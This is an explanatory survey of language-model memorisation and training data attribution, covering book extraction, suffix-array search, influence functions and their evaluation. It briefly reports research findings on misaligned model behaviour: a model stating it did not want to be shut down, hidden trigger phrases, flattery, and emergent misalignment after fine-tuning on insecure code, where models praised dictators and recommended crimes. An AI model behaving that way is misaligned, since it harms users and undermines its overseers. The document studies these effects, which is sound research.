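Models of similar size differed greatly in how much of a book could be extracted from them. For *The Alchemist*, the share was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose developers have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Even among Llama models of similar size, all trained on Books3, newer versions usually memorised more of a book than older ones.

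These figures describe short pieces, each prompted with the real text just before it, so they don't imply that a model can recite a whole book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could do this with *Harry Potter*. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words, using a search for the most probable continuation. The copy had small differences in formatting and an occasional skipped line, and it scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

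Longer prompts can extract much more memorised text. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Prompt length made no difference for *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training. No continuation in the 2025 books tested came anywhere near the 0.1% threshold, except for that novel's copyright notice and popular quotations.

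A model may have memorised a passage from a source other than the book in which a researcher finds it. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, completed four passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Quotations in other sources may also help explain why models memorise popular books. In the Hubble experiment, which set the number of copies of each passage at random, models memorised passages from popular and little-read books about equally well. In ordinary training data, a popular book probably appears in more copies and quotations.

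*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that production models, not just open-weight ones, can output substantial, nearly verbatim parts of copyrighted books despite their safeguards.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Prompting a model with text from a book shows what it can be made to reproduce. Measuring how much of an ordinary answer already exists in the training data requires searching the whole corpus for every phrase in the answer. Reading through trillions of tokens each time would be far too slow.

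Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solve this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Take the six-word corpus "the cat sat the cat slept". In alphabetical order, the texts starting at each word are:

| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat the cat slept |
| 5 | cat slept |
| 3 | sat the cat slept |
| 6 | slept |
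| 1 | the cat sat the cat slept |
| 4 | the cat slept |

The index stores only the positions (2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4) alongside the corpus. All occurrences of a phrase are neighbours in this order, so "the cat" occupies the last two rows and occurs twice. To find those rows, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase and repeats. Each step halves the list, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. Infini-gram needs 7 bytes of storage per token and can count a phrase of any length in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds.

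*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to search the complete training data of OLMo 2, including its post-training examples. For each position in an answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the data. It needs only one search per position, because the longest match is always next to the place where the rest of the answer would fall in the sorted list. It discards runs that continue past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer run.

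Most of the remaining matches are uninteresting, so the program ranks them by the product of their tokens' frequencies, treating a lower product as more distinctive. Three tokens that each make up one in 100,000 of the corpus give $10^{-15}$, so they rank above five tokens that each make up one in 100, which give $10^{-10}$. For an answer of 458 tokens, the program keeps the 23 most distinctive matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and sorts them by how closely their topic fits the conversation. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds.

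In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the program found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. This match does not show that the model got the line from there. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. Identifying causes is a question for data attribution.

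### How much of ordinary output matches

Researchers often describe originality by n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens or words, and novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that never occur in the training data. It has to be low for short sequences, whoever writes the text. Suppose five tokens each make up 1% of a corpus of 4.6 trillion, and the corpus is in random order. Any particular arrangement of the five would still occur about

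$$4.6 \times 10^{12} \times (0.01)^5 = 460$$

times. Real language is far more repetitive than that. When Liu, Min and colleagues compared human writing with the Pile, after removing overlapping documents, the median token came after a run of six tokens that already existed in the corpus. A match of six or seven tokens is therefore no sign of copying.

Whether language models' text is more or less novel than human writing depends on which human writing it is compared with. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that models' sequences of more than six words were novel more often than those in held-out human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found the same when it compared the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with held-out text from the Pile. But a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with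 the training data, because the same web text appeared in both sets. Compared with human text written after the Pile was collected, the model's sequences of more than four tokens were less novel. Larger models also produced less novel text than smaller ones.

Even a very long match between a model's output and its training data can be ordinary text. One 64-token sequence that Pythia generated, a block of code that loads Linux libraries, occurs 213,000 times in the Pile.

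The best measurements for chat assistants come from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which tested 2024 versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini on ordinary requests for stories, essays, letters and tutorials. It searched the responses for strings of at least 50 characters, roughly eight or nine words, that also appeared in 10 terabytes of web text. These strings made up 7% to 15% of the models' writing, depending on the model. Real conversations from two public collections gave similar rates.

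Models produced at least three times as much matching text when asked for explanatory writing as when asked for creative writing. Matching text made up more than 27% of encyclopedia entries on average. Very long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of answers containing a matching string of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

When people did the same tasks, less of their text usually matched. The median human text had no 50-character match, while the median for some models reached 7.5%. Human film reviews were an exception, averaging above 7%, because a few reviewers had plagiarised.

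Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after their training cutoffs. The share of the output that matched existing web text was nearly twice as high for the earlier events. This suggests that part of the overlap comes from memorisation and much of the rest from common news phrases. The comparison is rough, because the web text ended in March 2022 and was only a stand-in for the models' secret training data.

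### Completing text removed from the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, used counterfactual retraining to test whether a model must have trained on a long passage to complete it word for word. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. It completed the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

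The new model still completed about 40% of them. The first model had memorised all of these passages by the greedy-completion test, but completing that 40% did not require an exact copy in the data. For every one of those that the researchers looked up, they found near-copies in the corpus that differed by a few characters or words.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with stricter filters. The strictest removed any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. Models still reproduced about 1% of the passages, mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as a count in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively reinventing a passage.

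A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also found a lot of boilerplate among passages that passed a 32-token completion test, and it questions whether such a strict test is a robust definition of memorisation.

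A model can even learn a text entirely from damaged copies. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a recent passage, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. A model with only 500 million parameters could then write out the original, although it had never trained on an intact copy. A developer who searched the training data for long exact matches would have found none.

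Some researchers take such results as evidence that verbatim output is an unreliable sign of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-copy should count as training on the passage, because the model has seen its content. Let $d$ be a measure of how much two strings differ and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference to ignore. A string $s$ then belongs to the training data $D$ if

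$$\text{some } y \in D \text{ has } d(y, s) \leq \varepsilon$$

By this definition, most of the 40% are memorised after all, but the Roman numerals are not, because a model completes counts it never saw in training just as well. The disagreement is largely about what "member" should mean. The looser definition makes more sense for privacy and copyright claims, where a copy with one comma changed usually matters as much as the original.

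Near-copies are also a problem for tools that search for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on seven-token snippets, which seldom contain a renamed variable. In snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs share, and the true source no longer came first in the results.

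## Estimating which training examples caused an output

Data attribution methods try to estimate influence directly by scoring each training example's contribution to a particular output. Text-matching tools such as OLMoTrace can't identify what caused an output, and they miss any document that influenced the output without sharing a phrase with it.

Most methods aim at the same target, which is the change in the output if a developer removed one example and trained the model again. Let $\theta^*(D)$ be the parameters that training produces from a dataset $D$, and let $m$ be any measurement of the trained model, such as the log probability it gives to an answer. The leave-one-out effect of example $z_k$ is

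$$\Delta_k = m(\theta^*(D \setminus z_k)) - m(\theta^*(D))$$

If $\Delta_k$ is negative, the example had been making the answer more likely. Computing $\Delta_k$ is counterfactual retraining applied to a single example, so scoring every document in a billion-document corpus would take a billion training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the trained model. Hampel introduced them into statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017.

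### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Deleting an example is a discrete change, which is hard to study with calculus. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore reduces the weight of example $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that the loss becomes $L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss on that example. The example has its full weight of $1/N$ when $\varepsilon = 0$ and is removed when $\varepsilon = 1/N$.

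The parameters $\theta(\varepsilon)$ that minimise the new loss must make its gradient zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*), \qquad H = \nabla^2 L(\theta^*)$$

Solving for $d\theta/d\varepsilon$ gives the rate at which the parameters move as the example loses weight. The chain rule converts this into a rate of change for the measurement, and multiplying by $1/N$ estimates the effect of removing the example completely:

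$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k$$

Each factor has a plain meaning:

- $\nabla \ell_k$, the gradient of the example's loss, is the direction in which the parameters would move to fit the example worse. The example had been pulling them the other way, and its removal lets them drift back. If the model already predicts the example perfectly, this gradient is zero.
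- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is steep, the other examples hold the parameters in place and they hardly move. Where it is flat, they move a long way.
- $\nabla m$ describes how much the measurement changes when the parameters move.

### The mean of four numbers

For example, a model might use a single parameter $\theta$ to predict each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on each number $x_i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2$, the average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 4. Removing 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the true effect on $\theta$ is $-2$.

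For the formula, the gradient of the loss on 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The curvature is 1, and the measurement is $\theta$ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1^{-1} \times (-6) = -1.5$$

The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small. The formula uses the curvature of the loss with 10 still in the data, but deleting 10 removes a quarter of that curvature as well as the pull towards 10. Dividing $-1.5$ by the remaining fraction of the curvature, 0.75, gives the correct answer, $-2$.

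This error shrinks as the dataset grows. Removing $x_k$ changes the mean $\bar{x}$ by $(\bar{x} - x_k)/(N-1)$, while the formula gives $(\bar{x} - x_k)/N$, so with a million numbers the estimate is off by one part in a million. The error doesn't shrink when the removed group is a large share of the data. For removing both 3 and 10, the formula gives $0.25 - 1.5 = -1.25$, but the mean falls from 4 to 1.5, a change of $-2.5$.

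Neural networks are harder to handle than a mean because their loss has many minima and training usually stops before reaching one. In some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature, then add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate for removing 10 shrinks from $-1.5$ to $-1$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that these changes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to approximate.

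### Making the formula fit a large model

For a model with 8 billion parameters, a single example's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. No computer can store that many, so every practical method simplifies or avoids the Hessian.

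EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between changes in different layers. It approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. The older K-FAC method uses the same approximation. EK-FAC adds a correction by measuring the size of the gradients along each direction defined by the two matrices.

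TracIn doesn't use the Hessian. A training step on example $k$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so it changes the loss on a test answer by about $-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla\ell_k$. TracIn adds up these products over saved versions of the model. Gradient similarity, a variant that needs less compute, uses only the final version. This amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction.

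TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This produces a much shorter list of numbers, and products between the short lists are close to products between the full gradients. The curvature matrix for the short lists is small enough to invert. TrackStar also rescales the gradients so that a few very large ones don't dominate the results. Because the lists are short, a researcher can store them once and reuse them for every new question. Heo and colleagues compress the lists further by keeping only one bit for each number, which brings storage below 16 kilobytes per example for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

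MAGIC, by contrast, uses a lot of computation to get an accurate result. It repeats the training run, saves intermediate states, and then works backwards through every step to calculate exactly how the output depends on each example's weight. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it needs the whole run. If a developer released only a model's final weights, researchers can use MAGIC only for fine-tuning they do themselves. SOURCE is a compromise that divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each.

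Even MAGIC computes a derivative. Applied to the mean of four numbers, with enough training to reach the minimum, it would also predict $-1.5$.

### Checking scores by retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the standard test of these methods. Researchers train many models on random subsets $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ of the data. For each subset, they add up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it, which gives a prediction of the output, and compare the predictions with what the models really do:

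$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i \ \text{ and } \ m(\theta^*(S_j)) \ \text{ over all } j$$

A method that ranks the models perfectly scores 1, and random scores average about 0. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and calculated the LDS for 50 test passages. The table adds TRAK and TracIn, which they did not test:

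| Method | What it computes | What it needs | Main assumption | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through training | The whole training run | Small changes in weight predict removal | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximate derivative through training | Several saved versions of the model | Curvature is constant within each segment | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function | Final model and passes over the data | Training reached a minimum, and layers don't interact | 0.26 |
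| TrackStar | Influence function on compressed gradients | Final model and a compact store of gradients | As for EK-FAC, and compression loses little | 0.18 |
| TRAK | Influence function on compressed gradients | Final model and a compact store of gradients | As for TrackStar | – |
| TracIn | Sum of gradient products | Several saved versions of the model | Curvature can be ignored | – |

MAGIC also uses a linear approximation and scores 0.98, so the methods that use less compute must score lower here because of their extra simplifications, not because of linearity. However, this result comes from one small model and a short fine-tuning run. MAGIC's scores also describe a particular run, so they may not apply to a run with a different random seed.

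An LDS takes hundreds of training runs, which is out of reach for a large model. The tail-patch test needs a single step. Researchers take the $k$ examples with the highest scores, train the finished model on them once, and see how much the probability of the output changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use the version

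$$\tau_k = \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

For a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a gradient step on the passage that TrackStar ranked highest changed the probability of a generated sentence by 4% on average, compared with 1.6% for a random passage. A step on the passage picked by BM25, a search formula that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, changed it by 159%. Shared words were less useful for a model trained on novels, where style matters more. Steps on BM25's top 20 passages changed the probability by 104%, and steps on those chosen by Berdoz and colleagues' method changed it by 471%.

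Their method nudges the model towards and away from the output and looks for training passages whose loss changes. This is close to running the tail-patch test in reverse, so the test may favour their method. However, they also retrained the model without the top passages for four outputs, and the loss rose most when they removed the passages their method had chosen. A more basic problem is that the tail-patch test measures what a passage would add now. As Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it.

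### Influence in larger models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues' *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first large study of this kind. Earlier work had covered models with up to 300 million parameters, and this study used the EK-FAC approximation to reach 52 billion. One test looked for the training passages that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared strings of words with the statement, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the passages were about survival instincts or AIs with humanlike emotions, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023).

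An arithmetic word problem gave a similar contrast. The most influential passage for the small model shared only the word "clip" with the problem, while the one for the large model explained the reasoning behind a similar problem. When the researchers translated the shutdown example into Korean and Turkish, the English passages kept more of their influence in the larger models.

A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage had nearly enough influence to account for a whole sentence of output. This is evidence against the idea that the models spliced these answers together from a few training passages. The trend towards abstraction is based on a limited number of examples that people read and interpreted. The researchers also didn't check it by retraining the models, which would have been extremely expensive at 52 billion parameters.

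In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues later applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They found that a document that strongly influenced a model's output on one mathematical problem tended to influence its output on others that needed the same method. Many of these documents set out a procedure, such as in a formula or code, without containing the answer. This fits the evidence from Gu and colleagues' slope experiment that models can learn a method from worked examples. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions, documents that supported the answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

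### Why the text that states a fact may score low

Tyler Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, had the same difficulty with facts. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a given fact. Many passages with high influence scores supported the answer indirectly, through what the model had learned about the people or places involved and the type of relation.

Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which training sentences most influenced the facts produced by a model they had trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten most influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% mentioned only one of the two places and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how the model learned, since sentences about Paris alone are far more common and make "Paris" a likely answer to many questions about cities. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without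 a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attributed these to a rescaling step that exaggerates the influence of very short texts.

A further cause lies in the training loss, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The usual loss is $-\log p$, and an alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients point the same way but differ in size:

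$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once a model has learned a fact, it assigns a probability $p$ close to 1 to the token that states it. At $p = 0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of what it would be without the factor, while at $p = 0.5$ it only halves it. The words that state the fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's score, which depends mostly on less predictable words instead.

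Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then used each method to search for the documents that taught a fact. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but under 10% when there were 50. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents written in the same format as the questions, TRAK found almost none of the documents that taught the facts.

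Switching to log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens greatly improved the results. In one case, gradient similarity found all of the right documents instead of 1% of them.

A method can estimate leave-one-out effects correctly without giving high scores to the documents that state a fact. If 50 documents teach the fact, removing one should change very little, so a perfect estimate could reasonably give each a low score. Yu and colleagues' retraining check is therefore more informative than testing whether a method finds those documents. On a separate set of real facts, they removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's standard scores and 40% with log-odds, which suggests that the standard scores had missed documents that mattered in this setting. For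 EK-FAC, the falls were 30% and 46%.

### How far to trust the scores

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the case against the method in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of examples and checked whether the example with the highest score was of the expected kind. For a harmful answer, for instance, they expected a harmful training example. They compared three influence methods with a simpler one that looks for training examples which produce a similar internal state in the model. The results for Llama 2 were:

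| Expected example | Influence methods | Similar internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, when half the data is harmful | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful, when 8% of the data is harmful | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentence with the same emotion | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same kind of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same hidden trigger phrase, out of five | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, damping makes the inverse Hessian so close to a multiple of the identity matrix that it contributes little. Second, fine-tuned models never clearly converge to a minimum. Third, changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning changed the parameters by the same amount, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe.

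The last argument is the weakest because it considers only how far the parameters moved, while the influence formula multiplies the movement by $\nabla m$, which takes its direction into account. The argument about damping holds only where the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$. The tests also assume that the most influential example belongs to the same category as the output, which is plausible for hidden triggers but less certain for emotions. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by internal state worked better on two tasks, but all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

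Matching internal states isn't a dependable replacement, however. The same technique did badly throughout Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where the questions had a different format from the documents that answered them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on several practical tasks and found that none was best at all of them and that simple baselines sometimes matched them.

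The controlled evaluation by Sindlinger and colleagues, from November 2026, comes closer to a fair test. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern, to confirm that the model had learned the pattern from those sentences. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained it. To isolate the pattern, they scored each sentence by the difference between its influence on a correct sentence and on an incorrect one. The best results ranged from 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where BM25 reached 100%. Many of the influential sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

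Facts were harder, with results of at most 35%, but the correct answer was unclear for them. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 points, so the model must have learned or guessed many of the facts from other text.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, confirmed by retraining that indirect examples are valuable. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

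The textbook derivation of influence functions requires a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks lack. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the same formula can be derived under other assumptions, as the limit of differentiating through a long training run. The formula is therefore less arbitrary for neural networks than its usual derivation suggests, although this doesn't make EK-FAC or TrackStar accurate approximations of it. Grosse and colleagues found their estimates competitive with slower ways of computing the formula, but this comparison doesn't test whether the formula predicts the effect of removing data.

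More accurate methods seem to work better in practice. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on biology text. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Methods that need less computation can find useful examples in bulk, but a high score for one document is weak evidence that the document caused an answer. The rankings also depend heavily on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, internal states and shared words agreed little on how to rank the training data, so they can't all be good estimates of the same effect.

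### Random seeds

Two training runs on identical data produce different models, and the influence scores computed from those models differ too. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found that the scores were very sensitive to the starting parameters, the order of the data and the number of examples per step. *f-INE* (2025) reports similar inconsistency for influence functions, TRAK and TracIn when only the order of the data changes.

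Better estimates alone would not solve this, because leave-one-out retraining was among the least stable methods in the 2021 comparison. Suppose the probability of an answer varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one document lowers its average by 0.001. Researchers would have to train about 20,000 models on each version of the corpus for the difference to reach twice its standard error. For a typical document in a large corpus, comparing one pair of runs may not reliably show whether the document caused the answer.

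Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose measuring how removing an example changes the whole range of models that training could produce. In a small regression problem, one point had the largest effect on the average prediction, but a neighbouring point had the largest effect overall. Removing the neighbouring point hardly changed the average but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. An ordinary influence score would have ranked that point as unimportant.

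### Groups of examples

Copyright claims and data filtering usually concern many documents at once. Most methods estimate the effect of removing a group $A$ by adding up the individual scores, an assumption that Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) write out in *STRIDE*:

$$\delta(A) \approx \sum_{z_i \in A} w_i$$

where $\delta(A)$ is the group's effect and $w_i$ is the effect of example $z_i$. The sum can be badly wrong when examples duplicate one another. If ten pages give the same birthday, their individual effects may all be zero, yet removing all ten erases the fact.

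STRIDE estimates the effects of individual training examples from the effects of groups. For each of up to 1,000 overlapping subsets of the training data, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates extra training on that subset. It then finds the few examples that best explain how the model responds to these adjustments. Dagli and colleagues report a higher LDS for pretraining data than earlier methods achieved, with less than a twelfth of the computation. STRIDE still assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, and part of its training objective encourages the adjustments to add up too.

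A group can also be the wrong unit. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of a small model's toxic output. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Common function words and odd tokens in harmless text had received high scores along with toxic passages. After correcting for this, the researchers suppressed about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level with little loss of fluency.

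Matlin and colleagues also warn that deleting a document, changing its weight and changing the mixture of sources are different interventions, so a good estimate for one may not hold for another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's data.

### Concepts instead of single answers

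A researcher may want to know why a model tends to flatter people, but no single reply represents that tendency. The probability of any one flattering reply also depends on its topic, grammar and length, so the training examples that most influenced it may relate more to those features than to flattery.

The influence formula allows any measurement $m$ that has a gradient. Kowal and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in a method called Concept Influence, which measures how strongly a concept is present inside the model. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal state for a text $x$, and $v$ is a direction in that space that represents flattery, a suitable measurement would be

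$$m(\theta) = v \cdot h(x)$$

Sindlinger and colleagues report that Kowal and colleagues found examples linked to generic features of the text when they used the standard measurement, and found examples of the trait itself more directly when they used the concept-based one. The quality of the result is limited by how well the direction $v$ represents the trait. If $v$ represents politeness, for example, the method will find polite examples.

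Quirke and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require looking inside the model. The model answers a prompt many times, another language model rates how strongly each answer shows the behaviour, and the ratings determine how much each answer counts in the measurement. In an earlier project, Jaburi and colleagues used this method to trace harmful behaviour to its training data. Filtering out the examples they found reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

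### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning makes it harder even to define the effect of removing a training example. For example, removing an early, highly rewarded answer about goblins would change the answers the model later wrote and learned from, so there is no fixed dataset to remove it from.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the effect of an answer as the change in the final model if one training step had left it out and training had then continued, with new answers sampled from the altered model. They estimate this by following a small change in the parameters, $\Delta$, from one step to the next:

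$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = A\,\Delta_{\text{now}} + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

$A$ describes how later training steps amplify or dampen the change, and $B$ describes how the change alters the answers the model samples in the current round.

An estimate that ignores later rounds of training can have the wrong sign. In a simulated moon-landing task, some actions looked harmful to the next update but improved the final result. In two simulated walking tasks, TracIn's LDS was 0.06 and 0.14, and the new method's was 0.19 and 0.22. Leaving out $B$ barely changed these scores, which suggests the effect on later samples is minor. But the test covered only two rounds of training, so a habit like the goblins had little time to grow.

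## Small training sets that change unrelated behaviour

In experiments since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned finished models on small datasets about one narrow subject, and this changed the models' behaviour on subjects that weren't in the data. To find out which feature of the data causes the change, researchers train a control model on a dataset that differs in that feature.

### Old bird names

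*Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, late 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on about 200 outdated bird names, given as answers to requests to name a species. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Models fine-tuned on modern bird names did not do this, so the cause was the age of the names, not the subject of birds.

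Unlike talkie, the bird-name model had already trained on modern text, and a list of birds contains no information about telegraphs. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed which parts of its earlier learning showed up in its answers. Text matching can't trace an answer about telegraphs to the bird names, although a method like Concept Influence might.

A similar experiment used German place names. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced it with Qwen3-14B, an open model. Each training example asked for a place related to a number and answered with a city, such as "Danzig" for 91. The dataset contained no nationalist text, but the fine-tuned model brought up German nationalism, the empire and the Nazi period without being asked.

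### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied effect of this kind. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code.

Betley and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they trained on secure code, which did not cause broad misbehaviour, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In the second, they kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted the code for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, the stated purpose must have made the difference.

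On eight questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards to show interesting behaviour, so 6% is probably the fairer figure.

Many models don't show emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, and found no such effect in seven models of 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code causes it only in versions specialised for programming. However, a general-purpose Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, tested by Nadaf, gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure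 code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, so the change of purpose did not remove the effect in this model.

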